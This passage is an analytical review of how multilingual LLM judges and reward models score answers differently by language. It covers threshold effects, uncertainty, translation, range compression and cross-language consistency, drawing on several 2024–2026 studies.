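The reward models' scores tended to fall as web share rose, with a strong rank correlation of −0.81 across 23 languages. The judges' scores followed web share more loosely and divide more clearly by writing script. All ten languages in non-Latin scripts are among the judges' 12 highest-scored, including Japanese, Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of text. The 11 lowest-scored all use the Latin script. Script divides the reward models' scores less clearly, because Chinese and Japanese both fall in the lower half.

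The evaluators agreed with one another less than the averages suggest. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, an earlier poster by Zhou, Resck and colleagues on the same experiments, listed the correlation between each pair of evaluators' language averages. Over all categories, the mean of the 28 correlations was only 0.31. Aya's averages were almost uncorrelated with those of three of the four reward models that the poster compared closely (0.06 each), and the correlation between M-Prometheus and Llama was −0.04. On Chat-Hard alone, the mean was 0.53. The poster described this agreement as remarkably high, while the later paper claims only that the evaluators largely agree on which languages lie at the extremes.

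M-Prometheus, the one judge trained for multilingual work, is a partial exception to this pattern. It scored English fourth-highest of the 23 languages and Arabic fourth-lowest, but it still scored Hindi, Greek and Persian highest. Its training may have removed some of the offset, but one model is too few to tell.

Language had a statistically significant effect on every evaluator's scores. However, the published test statistics imply that it accounts for only about 0.6% to 1.3% of the variation, since scores differ far more between answers than between languages. An offset of this size has little effect on any single score, but it matters when a developer averages many scores or applies one threshold to all of them.

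### Why pairwise accuracy misses it

To test the effect of a fixed threshold, Zhou and colleagues set one for each evaluator and category at the median score over all languages. An evaluator with no offset between languages would accept about half the answers in each. For the reward models, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by 43.0 percentage points on Chat-Hard, 36.9 on Safety, 33.8 on Chat and 20.1 on Reasoning. These gaps appear to be averages over the four models, and the gap for a single model can be larger.

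On Safety, Skywork-LLaMA put the better answer first in 93% of pairs in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would see the six-point drop and miss the 44-point rise in accepted worse answers.

One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. The threshold lay between these scores, so the worse answer failed in English and passed in Ukrainian.

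If a judge raises every score in a language by the same amount, the increase cancels out when it compares two answers in that language, just as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula. But the increase can change whether an answer passes a fixed threshold T. If the worse answer scores s in English and the judge adds b in Ukrainian, the answer passes in Ukrainian when s + b > T, so a large enough b will get any answer through.

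Even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages. Overall, the eight evaluators averaged 80% to 91% accuracy, with ties counted as correct. Judges that give whole numbers from 1 to 5 tie often, so their true ability to separate the two answers is probably lower.

Zhou and colleagues warn that harmful content in lower-resource languages will pass safety filters more easily. The Ukrainian result supports this only in part, because some of the Safety prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, for which the worse answer is a needless refusal. The 67% acceptance rate for worse answers is therefore calculated over some overcautious answers as well as harmful ones.

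### Two newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on two categories with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Qwen3-32B, which wrote out its reasoning first.

| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest average | Rank correlation with web share | Gap in acceptance rate | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek | English, Korean, Japanese |
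| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew | English, French, Japanese |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew | English, French, Italian |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek | French, English, Italian |

The correlations are stronger than the loose association among the older judges, and GPT-4.1-mini's low scores for Japanese and Korean suggest that script isn't the main factor for that model. Newer models don't reliably have smaller offsets. Qwen 2.5 72B's averages spanned 0.46 points on Safety and 0.84 on Chat-Hard, so Qwen3-32B's range was much wider on Safety and slightly narrower on Chat-Hard. The two models also differ in size and in the use of written reasoning, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

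Zhou and colleagues call both judges frontier models, but much stronger models exist now. Their results show that the offset persisted from one generation of models to the next, but whether the best current judges still have it is an open question.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

Language models generally perform worse in languages with less training data, so one might expect their scores there to be lower or more erratic. Higher scores are harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues suspected that an evaluator with only a vague idea of what a good Hindi answer looks like applies a looser standard. To test this, they split each score into four parts:

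score = content + β × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

Content is the score the answer would get if language played no role. β is how much the score rises with each unit of uncertainty. The language baseline is whatever a language adds to or subtracts from the score beyond the effect of uncertainty. If uncertainty fully explained the score differences between languages, the baselines would all be zero.

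Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty mainly with negative log-likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is large when the token is unexpected. The researchers added up these values over all the tokens in an answer, using probabilities from the base model behind each reward model.

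For texts with parallel content, the total negative log-probability seems a better measure of how unfamiliar a language is to a model than the average per token. The average doesn't penalise long texts, but it can understate unfamiliarity because the software that divides text into tokens cuts words in less familiar languages into more pieces. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. As a single token, the word adds ln 8, or about 2.08, to the total. If the software cuts the word into three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the total is 3 × ln 2, which is also about 2.08, but the average per token falls to 0.69, so the same word looks only a third as unfamiliar.

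A problem with the total is that it rises with the number of tokens in an answer. With the Llama base model behind URM-LLaMA, the total averaged 9,441 for answers in Hebrew and 3,603 for the same answers in English. The averages per token were almost equal, at 33.97 and 33.52, so the Hebrew total was higher almost entirely because the Hebrew text had more tokens, roughly 280 per answer against 110. This makes it hard to tell whether a correlation with the total comes from uncertainty or from the number of tokens, especially since LLM judges are known to favour longer answers.

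The values per token are also implausibly high. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average about 11.8. An average of 33 is far worse than random guessing, which suggests an error in the calculation. Results based on these values need confirmation.

With that caution, languages with a higher total got higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 across all the reward models combined. It was lower for individual models, ranging from 0.35 for URM-LLaMA (not statistically significant) to 0.67 for BTRM-Qwen. In Reasoning, Skywork-Gemma's correlation was −0.66, the opposite of the expected direction.

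Measures that don't use token probabilities are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge each answer five times and measured how much the five written judgments differed in meaning. Languages in which the judgments varied more also got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Across individual answers, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24. URM-LLaMA rates five attributes of each answer, and Zhou and colleagues treated disagreement among these ratings as another sign of uncertainty. This disagreement correlated with the score at 0.73 across languages and 0.92 across individual answers. The 0.92 correlation is so high that the disagreement may reflect little besides the score itself.

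### Three regressions and the slopes within a language

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether language still predicted scores after accounting for uncertainty. They fitted three regressions for each reward model and category. The first predicted scores from the summed negative log-likelihood, the second from language, and the third from both. If uncertainty explained the whole language effect, the third would explain no more of the variation in scores than the first. The table gives the share each regression explained in four of the 16 cases.

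| Reward model and category | Uncertainty only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen, Reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| URM-LLaMA, Safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-LLaMA, Chat-Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma, Chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 cases, all except URM-LLaMA on Safety. The relative contributions of language and uncertainty varied so much that no single explanation fits all four reward models. Language explained far more than uncertainty for Skywork-LLaMA on Chat-Hard, but far less for BTRM-Qwen on Reasoning.

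None of the three regressions includes the content term from the equation above. A long mathematical solution has a higher total than a short greeting in any language, so its length and difficulty count as uncertainty here. Because the answers are parallel, Zhou and colleagues could have isolated the effect of language much better by giving each answer its own term, shared across the 23 languages.

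The strongest evidence against uncertainty as the full explanation comes from comparisons within a single language. If uncertainty raises scores, the Hindi answers that surprise the model most should score higher than other Hindi answers. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of the four reward models in each of the 23 languages, for a total of 92 per category. The table counts the significant slopes.

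| Category | Score rises with uncertainty | Score falls with uncertainty | No significant slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4 | 23 | 65 |
| Chat-Hard | 23 | 42 | 27 |
| Reasoning | 73 | 0 | 19 |
| Safety | 43 | 1 | 48 |

The results for Reasoning and Safety fit the hypothesis, but nearly all the significant slopes in Chat contradict it. In Chat-Hard, the results vary by reward model. BTRM-Qwen's scores rose with uncertainty in all 23 languages, while URM-LLaMA's fell in all of them. If an evaluator gives lower scores to more surprising chat answers within Hindi but still scores Hindi above English, something about the language as a whole must be affecting its scores. The baseline in the equation includes this effect but doesn't explain it.

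The slopes have the same weakness as the regressions. Within a language, total uncertainty grows with the length of an answer, and a long bad answer may score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The negative slopes are good evidence against a simple rule that more uncertainty brings higher scores, but they don't show how uncertainty would affect scores if length and content stayed fixed.

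### Translation and the quality of the answers

A language offset is only meaningful if the answers are equally good in every language. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as fully professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues, who made them, report using Google Translate. They then had people evaluate the translations and removed prompts that contained several errors or depended on English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon".

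Native speakers checked a sample of the translations in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish by picking the better of two answers to each prompt. Gureja and colleagues then compared these choices with the original English labels. Agreement in Hindi rose from 84.1% to 94.2% after the team filtered the data and corrected some of the labels. Final agreement was 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. This is good evidence that the better answer stayed better after translation, but it doesn't show that a translated answer is as good as its English original, which is the assumption behind a language offset. Native speakers did not do this check for Greek, Hebrew or Persian.

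Translation quality affects evaluators. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system, pairwise accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They did not test human translations.

Clumsy translation should normally lower a score. If the Hindi answers read worse than the English ones and still scored higher, the true offset is larger than the measured one. But machine translation could also raise scores by tidying up spelling or grammar that made the original answer look bad, and judges may give higher scores to the kind of text it produces.

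Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, found signs of a preference for machine-translated text. They took 200 human-written texts in each of 30 languages and machine-translated each into another language and back. GPT-4o then picked the better of the two versions, and they counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. GPT-4o slightly preferred the machine-translated version in high-resource languages and preferred it much more strongly in low-resource ones. A judge with this preference would score machine-translated Hindi too high even if it scored human-written Hindi without bias.

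In the same experiments, machine versions won more often when they were more predictable to the model than the human text was. This matches the negative slopes for chat, where surprising answers scored lower within a language. Between languages the pattern is reversed, with higher scores where text is less predictable. Both patterns can hold if evaluators favour predictable text within each language but give higher scores overall in languages they handle less well.

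The English answers were the only ones in the study not translated with Google Translate, so their low score may partly reflect the difference between original and translated text. That difference can't explain why Hindi averaged 3.71 and Italian 3.20, since Google Translate produced both sets of answers, although its quality may vary between the two languages. Repeating the experiment with human translations would resolve much of this uncertainty.

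### A higher score or a narrower range

Because Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers, either of two errors could explain their results. A judge may add the same amount to every answer in a language, or it may distinguish good answers from bad ones so poorly that it scores bad ones too high and good ones too low.

Suppose a judge gives a good answer 4.5 and a bad one 1.5 in English. With an offset of half a point, the scores in another language would be 5.0 and 2.0. With a narrower range, they might be 4.0 and 2.0. The bad answer's score rises from 1.5 to 2.0 in both cases, so a study of the bad answer alone can't distinguish them. The two errors need different corrections, because subtracting half a point would fix the offset but, with the narrower range, would lower the good answer's score from 4.0 to 3.5.

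*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluators' scores for good and bad answers in 122 languages. The prompts asked for an example of a reading test. The good answer was a human-translated passage with a matching question, and the bad one combined a passage, a question and answer choices that didn't belong together. In lower-resource languages, GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus 2 and Skywork-LLaMA all tended to give good answers lower scores and bad answers higher scores, which narrowed the range. Prometheus 2 gave one bad answer a 1 in English, with feedback that the passage and question were unrelated. It gave the same answer a 5 in Amharic, with positive feedback on how well they matched.

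Skywork-LLaMA was also in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where it had some of the largest gaps between languages, so part of its apparent leniency could be due to a narrower range of scores. The spread of scores within each language also suggests this. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, the reward models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English, the largest of all, and about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, the smallest.

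A narrower range is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The judges gave the worse Chat answers an average of 3.72 in English, already above the midpoint of the scale, and 4.14 in Hindi. If scores had only been drawn toward the midpoint, the Hindi average would have been lower than the English one. The bad answers also differed in quality, since Son and colleagues' were incoherent, while many of the worse answers in RewardBench are decent but paired with better ones. Evaluators probably both narrow the range and inflate scores, in proportions that depend on the evaluator and on how bad the answers are. Scoring the better answer from each pair as well would help to distinguish the two errors.

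### When English is one of the options

A judge that gives higher scores to Hindi answers may still choose an English answer over a Hindi one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge compared a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in the other language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

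Aya Expanse 32B preferred English answers to those in another language, even when the question was in that language. Yet in pointwise scoring it gave Hindi answers an average of 4.32 and English ones 3.84. M-Prometheus 14B usually favoured answers in the language of the question. Some of these preferences are defensible, since a person who asks in English generally wants an English reply, but that reason doesn't justify Aya's preference for English answers to questions in other languages.

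The contrast suggests that the offset depends on the judge seeing one language at a time. When the judge scores a Hindi answer without an English one for comparison, it applies whatever standard it has for Hindi. That standard no longer helps the Hindi answer when the judge sees an English one beside it. Several earlier studies cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* found lower pointwise scores for low-resource languages, so the direction of the offset may also vary with the task and the quality of the answers.

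### An offset is not inflation

The offset alone can't show score inflation, because no native speakers scored the answers in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The judges' scores averaged 3.71 in Hindi and 3.25 in English. If native speakers would give the answers about 3.7 in both languages, the judges are too harsh in English. If they would give about 3.2, the judges are too generous in Hindi, and if they would give 2.5, the judges are too generous in both.

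The last case seems the most likely, though the evidence comes from another judge and other texts. GPT-4 gave higher scores than native speakers did in all ten languages of PARIKSHA, and in earlier work it rarely gave a low score when people disagreed. But how much a judge inflates scores relative to native speakers is a poor predictor of which languages get higher scores for the same content. In PARIKSHA, GPT-4's inflation was smaller in Hindi than in eight of the nine other Indian languages, yet Hindi has the highest scores of all the languages that Zhou and colleagues tested with prompted judges.

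When the same text scores higher in some languages than in others, a filter with a single threshold holds speakers of different languages to different standards. This is harmful whichever language's scores are right. Adjusting each language's average score can narrow the gap, but only ratings from native speakers can show where the common standard should be.

### How low the resources go

"Lower-resource" in this study means lower than English or French. Hindi, Hebrew and Persian, which received some of the highest scores, are far from the least-resourced languages. Gureja and colleagues list Hindi and Persian in class 4 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme and Hebrew in class 3. They also list Arabic, Greek, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian in class 3, and the other languages in the set in class 4 or 5, except Chinese in traditional characters, which they list in class 0.

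Resource class doesn't explain the scores within this range. Hindi and Italian are both in class 4, yet they are at opposite ends of the judges' scores. Their shares of the web differ much more, so the trend appears with web share as the measure of resources and largely disappears with resource class.

Extending the trend to languages such as Yoruba or Nepali would be a guess. Scores in these languages might be even higher, or a judge might handle the language so poorly that its scores no longer depend on the answer. The MM-Eval results, which cover many more languages, make the second possibility a serious one. It would be a bigger problem than a high average, because the judge could not tell good answers from bad ones.

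## Telling good answers from bad in a low-resource language

Pairwise accuracy, with native speakers' preferences as the standard and each tie counted as half right, gives an exact measure of a judge's discrimination within a language:

discrimination = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.5. A judge that gives every answer a 4 also scores 0.5, but it would score 1 if ties counted as correct, as they did in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

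A judge's average score is weak evidence of how well it tells good answers from bad, because swapping the scores it gave the best and worst answers in a set would not change the average.

### A correct average by accident

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) found an LLM judge that got the average score right but ranked the stories poorly. They had language models write 199 short illustrated stories about living with diabetes, about 40 for each of five African communities: Kikuyu and Luo (Kenya), Hausa (Nigeria), AmaXhosa (South Africa) and Xichangana (Mozambique). Two to six people from each community scored its stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted local life, and five LLM judges then scored the same stories on the same scale. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest in English, so the study tests the judges' knowledge of the communities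 more than their knowledge of the languages.

The table gives scores from the human raters and from one LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Agreement among the human raters is measured by an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores.

| Community | People's average | Agreement among people | GPT-5.5's average | GPT-5.5's correlation with people | Range for all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
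| Luo | 65.6 | 0.63 | 62 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 0.81 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 0.60 | 61 | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 0.33 | 61 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 0.63 | 63 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa stories almost exactly matched the human raters' average, but its scores for individual stories barely correlated with theirs. None of the five judges had a statistically significant correlation with the human raters on these stories after correction for the number of tests. A developer who compared only the averages would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was most reliable for the AmaXhosa community.

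GPT-5.5 seems to have matched the AmaXhosa raters' average by accident. Its averages, calculated from the human averages and the published gaps, lie between 60 and 63 for every community, while the human averages range from 24.5 to 76.2, and the AmaXhosa raters happened to average 63. Some of the variation in the human averages may come from stricter raters in some communities, since nobody scored stories for more than one community.

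Disagreement between the two AmaXhosa raters doesn't explain the low correlation. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.77, so a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.88 (√0.77). The small sample is a bigger concern, because with 40 stories the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.54.

### Fourteen models in Odia

The pointwise scores that Watts and colleagues collected for Odia are at the wrong level and rank the models in the wrong order. The table gives each model's average score over 20 answers, on a scale from 0 to 5.

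| Model | Native speakers | GPT-4 as judge | Inflation | GPT-4's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 3.30 | 5.00 | 1.70 | 1 (tied) |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 5.00 | 2.45 | 1 (tied) |
| Navarasa | 2.40 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 9 |
| AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca | 2.25 | 3.80 | 1.55 | 8 |
| AryaBhatta-Llama3GenZ | 1.60 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.50 | 4.90 | 3.40 | 4 |
| AryaBhatta-GemmaUltra | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.20 | 10 |
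| Llama-3 8B | 1.05 | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3 |
| SamwaadLLM | 0.65 | 4.05 | 3.40 | 6 |
| OdiaGenAI-Odia | 0.20 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.00 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 13 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14 |

GPT-4's scores are too high and, near the top, too close together. It gave five models scores of 4.60 or more, while native speakers' averages for the same five ranged from 0 to 3.30. The rankings also differed. Navarasa, a version of Gemma 7B further trained on Indian languages, ranked third with native speakers and ninth with GPT-4, while Llama-3 8B ranked eighth with native speakers and third with GPT-4.

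GPT-3.5-Turbo is the most extreme case. Native speakers gave all its answers the lowest possible score, perhaps by using a gibberish option that GPT-4 didn't have. GPT-4 gave the same answers an average of 1.90 out of 2 for linguistic acceptability alone.

GPT-4 inflated the models' scores by between 0 and 4.60 points, and this unevenness changed the ranking. Adding two points to every score would have left the order unchanged.

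Native speakers gave the two models different average scores in 85 of the 91 possible pairs. GPT-4 ordered 63 of those pairs correctly and 21 incorrectly, and tied one, for a discrimination of 0.75. But 30 of the 85 pairs compared a better model with Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, which produced almost nothing usable in Odia. GPT-4 got all 30 right. On the other 55 pairs, its discrimination was 0.61, not far above guessing. It would probably be lower still for single answers, because averaging over 20 answers removes some of the judge's errors.

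GPT-4's ranking agreed much more closely with the native speakers' when it compared two Odia answers side by side, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.53 to 0.78. Navarasa moved up to fourth place, and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to tenth, where native speakers also put it in their own comparisons. Part of the gain may come from averaging, since each model took part in about 286 comparisons but received only 20 single scores. Even so, GPT-4 could evidently detect that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were worse than most of the others, although it had scored them at 4.60 when it saw them alone.

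### Inflation or a pull toward the middle

Watts and colleagues describe GPT-4 as overly optimistic. But when most of the answers are poor, a narrower range of scores, like the one Son and colleagues found in lower-resource languages, could produce the same high averages.

Suppose a judge halves the distance between each answer's correct score and 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. An answer that deserves 1 gets 2, and one that deserves 5 gets 4. If 80 of 100 answers deserve 1 and the other 20 deserve 5, the correct average is 1.8 and the judge's is 2.4. It seems to inflate scores by 0.6. If 20 answers deserve 1 and 80 deserve 5, the correct average is 4.2 and the judge's is 3.6, so the same judge now seems too harsh by the same amount. In general, for a judge that keeps a share k of each answer's distance from the midpoint,

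apparent inflation = (1 − k) × (3 − correct average)

Models tend to write worse answers in low-resource languages. A judge that has trouble telling good answers from bad would therefore inflate scores more in those languages, even if it had no tendency to be generous. PARIKSHA's finding is consistent with this, since GPT-4 inflated scores most in Odia, where native speakers gave the lowest ratings.

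Other figures from the same study don't fit a pull toward the middle. Native speakers' average in Hindi was 3.49, well above the midpoint of 2.5, so such a pull should have made GPT-4's average lower. GPT-4's average was higher, at 4.27. In Odia, the three weakest models stayed at or near 0 under GPT-4, and its averages covered a wider range than the native speakers' did. GPT-4 seems to have given low scores to gibberish and high scores to most other answers.

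The scores for the African stories are more consistent with a pull toward one point. All five judges scored higher than people did in Xichangana, where people gave the lowest scores, and lower than people did in Kikuyu, where people gave the highest. But the judges' averages were around 60 to 70 out of 100, so that point may not be the middle of the scale.

Son and colleagues measure the loss of range with a language consistency index. For each language, they subtract the average score of the bad answers from that of the good ones. They divide this gap by the largest gap in any language, and then average the results:

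index = average over languages of (gap in the language / largest gap)

A judge whose gaps between good and bad answers are 3, 3 and 1.5 points in three languages gets (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83. Adding a constant to every score in a language leaves the gap unchanged, so the index responds to a narrower range of scores but is unaffected by inflation. Its weakness is that it compares a judge only with itself, so a judge that scores good answers just 0.2 points above bad ones in every language gets a perfect 1.

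The gap can also narrow because a judge sometimes guesses, which does more harm to its ranking of answers. The judge above moves every score halfway to 3 but still puts every good answer above every bad one, so its discrimination is 1. Another judge might give the correct score half the time and otherwise pick a number from 1 to 5 at random. Its bad answers would also average 2 and its good ones 4, but its discrimination would be only about 0.83. Prometheus 2 gave one incoherent reading test a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic, which looks more like guessing than a drift toward 3.

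To tell these accounts apart, researchers need scores from both native speakers and the judge for each answer, with plenty of good and bad answers in each language. Inflation would raise the judge's scores for good answers, a pull toward the middle would lower them, and guessing would scatter the scores widely among answers of the same quality. The Odia data contain too few good answers to distinguish these patterns, since even the best model averaged only 3.30.

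### Obvious winners and close calls

Judges often look better at discrimination than they are because test pairs tend to have an obvious winner. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For two answers whose true quality differs by d, the chance that the judge orders them correctly is

P(right order) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

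where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ equal to 1 point, the judge is right 98% of the time when the answers differ by 3 points and 64% of the time when they differ by half a point. A test made of the first kind of pair would make this judge seem nearly perfect, though it would mislabel more than a third of the second kind.

The reading tests in MM-Eval are kept easy so that any difference between languages stands out. Its other five sets of pairs vary in what they require. The table gives the accuracy of five evaluators, averaged over the languages in each set. Guessing would give 50%.

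| Evaluator | Chat | Mathematics | Rhymes, spelling and sound | Mixed languages | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 82.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 82.9% | 87.1% | 69.2% | 37.6% |
| Self-Taught-Evaluator 70B | 63.1% | 71.7% | 60.4% | 97.6% | 53.9% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 74.8% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Skywork-LLaMA | 63.5% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 81.7% |

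In the mixed-languages set, the bad answer is a copy of the good one with foreign words inserted. Self-Taught-Evaluator, an open judge from the Llama family, almost always chose the good answer in this set, but it was right on only 63% of the chat pairs. These are ordinary chatbot answers ranked by people, so they are the closest to the preference data that a judge would label in practice. None of the 12 evaluators Son and colleagues tested scored above 75% on them. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people also disagree about which of two decent answers is better.

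On the Safety pairs, GPT-4 was wrong more often than chance, so it could tell the answers apart but preferred the harmful one that did as the user asked. An evaluator could also do well on these pairs simply by favouring fluent text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe refusals directly in each language, while the harmful answers went through Google Translate and read less fluently.

The accuracies above 90% that Zhou and colleagues found on translated English pairs are therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators compare answers of similar quality in the same languages. Son and colleagues also checked which benchmarks predict how well an evaluator picks the best of several answers to a question, a task that often involves small differences. An evaluator's rank on MM-Eval was a statistically significant predictor, while its rank on English and machine-translated benchmarks was not.

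### Weak language skills, missing cultural knowledge, fluency and length

A judge may be poor at telling good answers from bad because it doesn't know the language well enough. Hada and colleagues tested this in 2023 by randomly shuffling 10% of the words in each text and checking whether GPT-4 lowered its score for linguistic acceptability. Shuffling produces worse texts without any human raters. For documents written from a short prompt, the score didn't fall for any of the 100 in Chinese or the 100 in Japanese.

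Hada and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in Chinese and Japanese, but also that these languages may tolerate changes in word order. The second explanation is more plausible for Japanese, which marks the role of each noun with a particle, than for Chinese, which relies heavily on word order. But even in Japanese, moving words at random would separate particles from their nouns. It is also possible that the shuffling changed very little, because neither language puts spaces between words and a program that looks for spaces would find almost nothing to move. Native speakers could test these explanations by rating the shuffled texts. Both languages have plenty of training data, so the result is not evidence of a problem specific to low-resource languages.

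In Odia, GPT-4 as judge reversed native speakers' ranking of two models on linguistic acceptability. The speakers gave GPT-4's own answers 0.30 out of 2 and Navarasa's 1.05, while GPT-4 gave them 2.00 and 1.25. Raters told Watts and colleagues that grammatical errors made many Odia and Tamil answers hard to read. Son and colleagues found that LLM evaluators did significantly worse in low-resource languages on answer pairs about rhyme, spelling and sound. Weak language skills can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4 ranked the Odia models fairly well when it compared two answers at once.

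Missing cultural knowledge must account for some of the rest, because judges struggled with AmaXhosa stories written in English. One AmaXhosa reader found a story that presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. Sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe. Knowing English well doesn't help a judge spot such mistakes, and a judge that recognised the words only as African might even score a story higher for including them. But the same judges tracked people's scores closely for Luo and Hausa, so either their knowledge is very uneven or the quality of those stories varied in more obvious ways.

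Ochieng and colleagues also looked at which passages shaped the verdicts. People and judges marked passages that reflected the community's culture, such as names, foods and forms of address, and assigned each to a category. The comparison uses F1, which combines the share of the judge's passages that people had marked with the share of people's passages that the judge found. For the Hausa stories, the results were:

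| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| Judge with itself, between runs | 0.82 |
| People with one another | 0.47 |
| Judge with people, more than half of the shorter passage shared and same category | 0.20 |
| Judge with people, identical passage and same category | 0.08 |

The judge marked nearly the same passages in each run, but they were seldom the ones people had marked. Repeating a run therefore tests whether a judge is stable, not whether it is right. The lowest figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the judge tended to mark whole sentences where people marked a few words. Allowing for partial overlap raises F1 to 0.20, which is still less than half the figure for people.

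The judges' overall scores for Hausa stories correlated with people's at 0.67 or higher, even though the judges and people mostly cited different passages. A judge can therefore tell good stories from bad despite this difference, but its quotations are poor evidence of what a person from the community would notice.

A judge without the relevant knowledge may score an answer by how fluent and confident it sounds. In the examples Watts and colleagues read, confident false claims often misled GPT-4. Fluency may also explain why the judges scored the Xichangana stories 36 to 45 points too high. Readers objected that the Portuguese in these stories was fluent but sounded Brazilian. An equally possible explanation is that the judges lacked knowledge of Mozambican Portuguese. A proper test would hold the content of an answer fixed and vary only its fluency.

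Length is a weaker explanation for why GPT-4 and native speakers disagreed. In the pairwise comparisons by Watts and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words. Native speakers favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did, so a preference for length is unlikely to be the main reason.

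## Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

Researchers can test a judge's consistency across languages without human raters. They have the judge assess the same content in several languages, one version at a time, and treat each language as a rater. If the judge marks an answer correct in German but its Thai translation incorrect, that counts as a disagreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa then measures agreement among the languages as it would among people.

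If an answer and its translation say the same thing but a judge gives them different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Consistent verdicts don't prove that the judge is right, though, because it can make the same mistake in every language.

### Correct answers in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) ran this test on five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. It used five parallel datasets that together cover 25 languages. The tasks were answering questions about a passage (XQuAD), solving maths problems, translating, summarising and writing the next line of a conversation. Each judge marked every answer twice, once as correct or incorrect and once with a grade from 1 to 5. The judges received their instructions in English and had to give a short justification.

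Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. The plain average of their published figures is lower, 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on yes/no verdicts, and Llama 3.3 was the least consistent, averaging 0.16. Kappa is lower for grades partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

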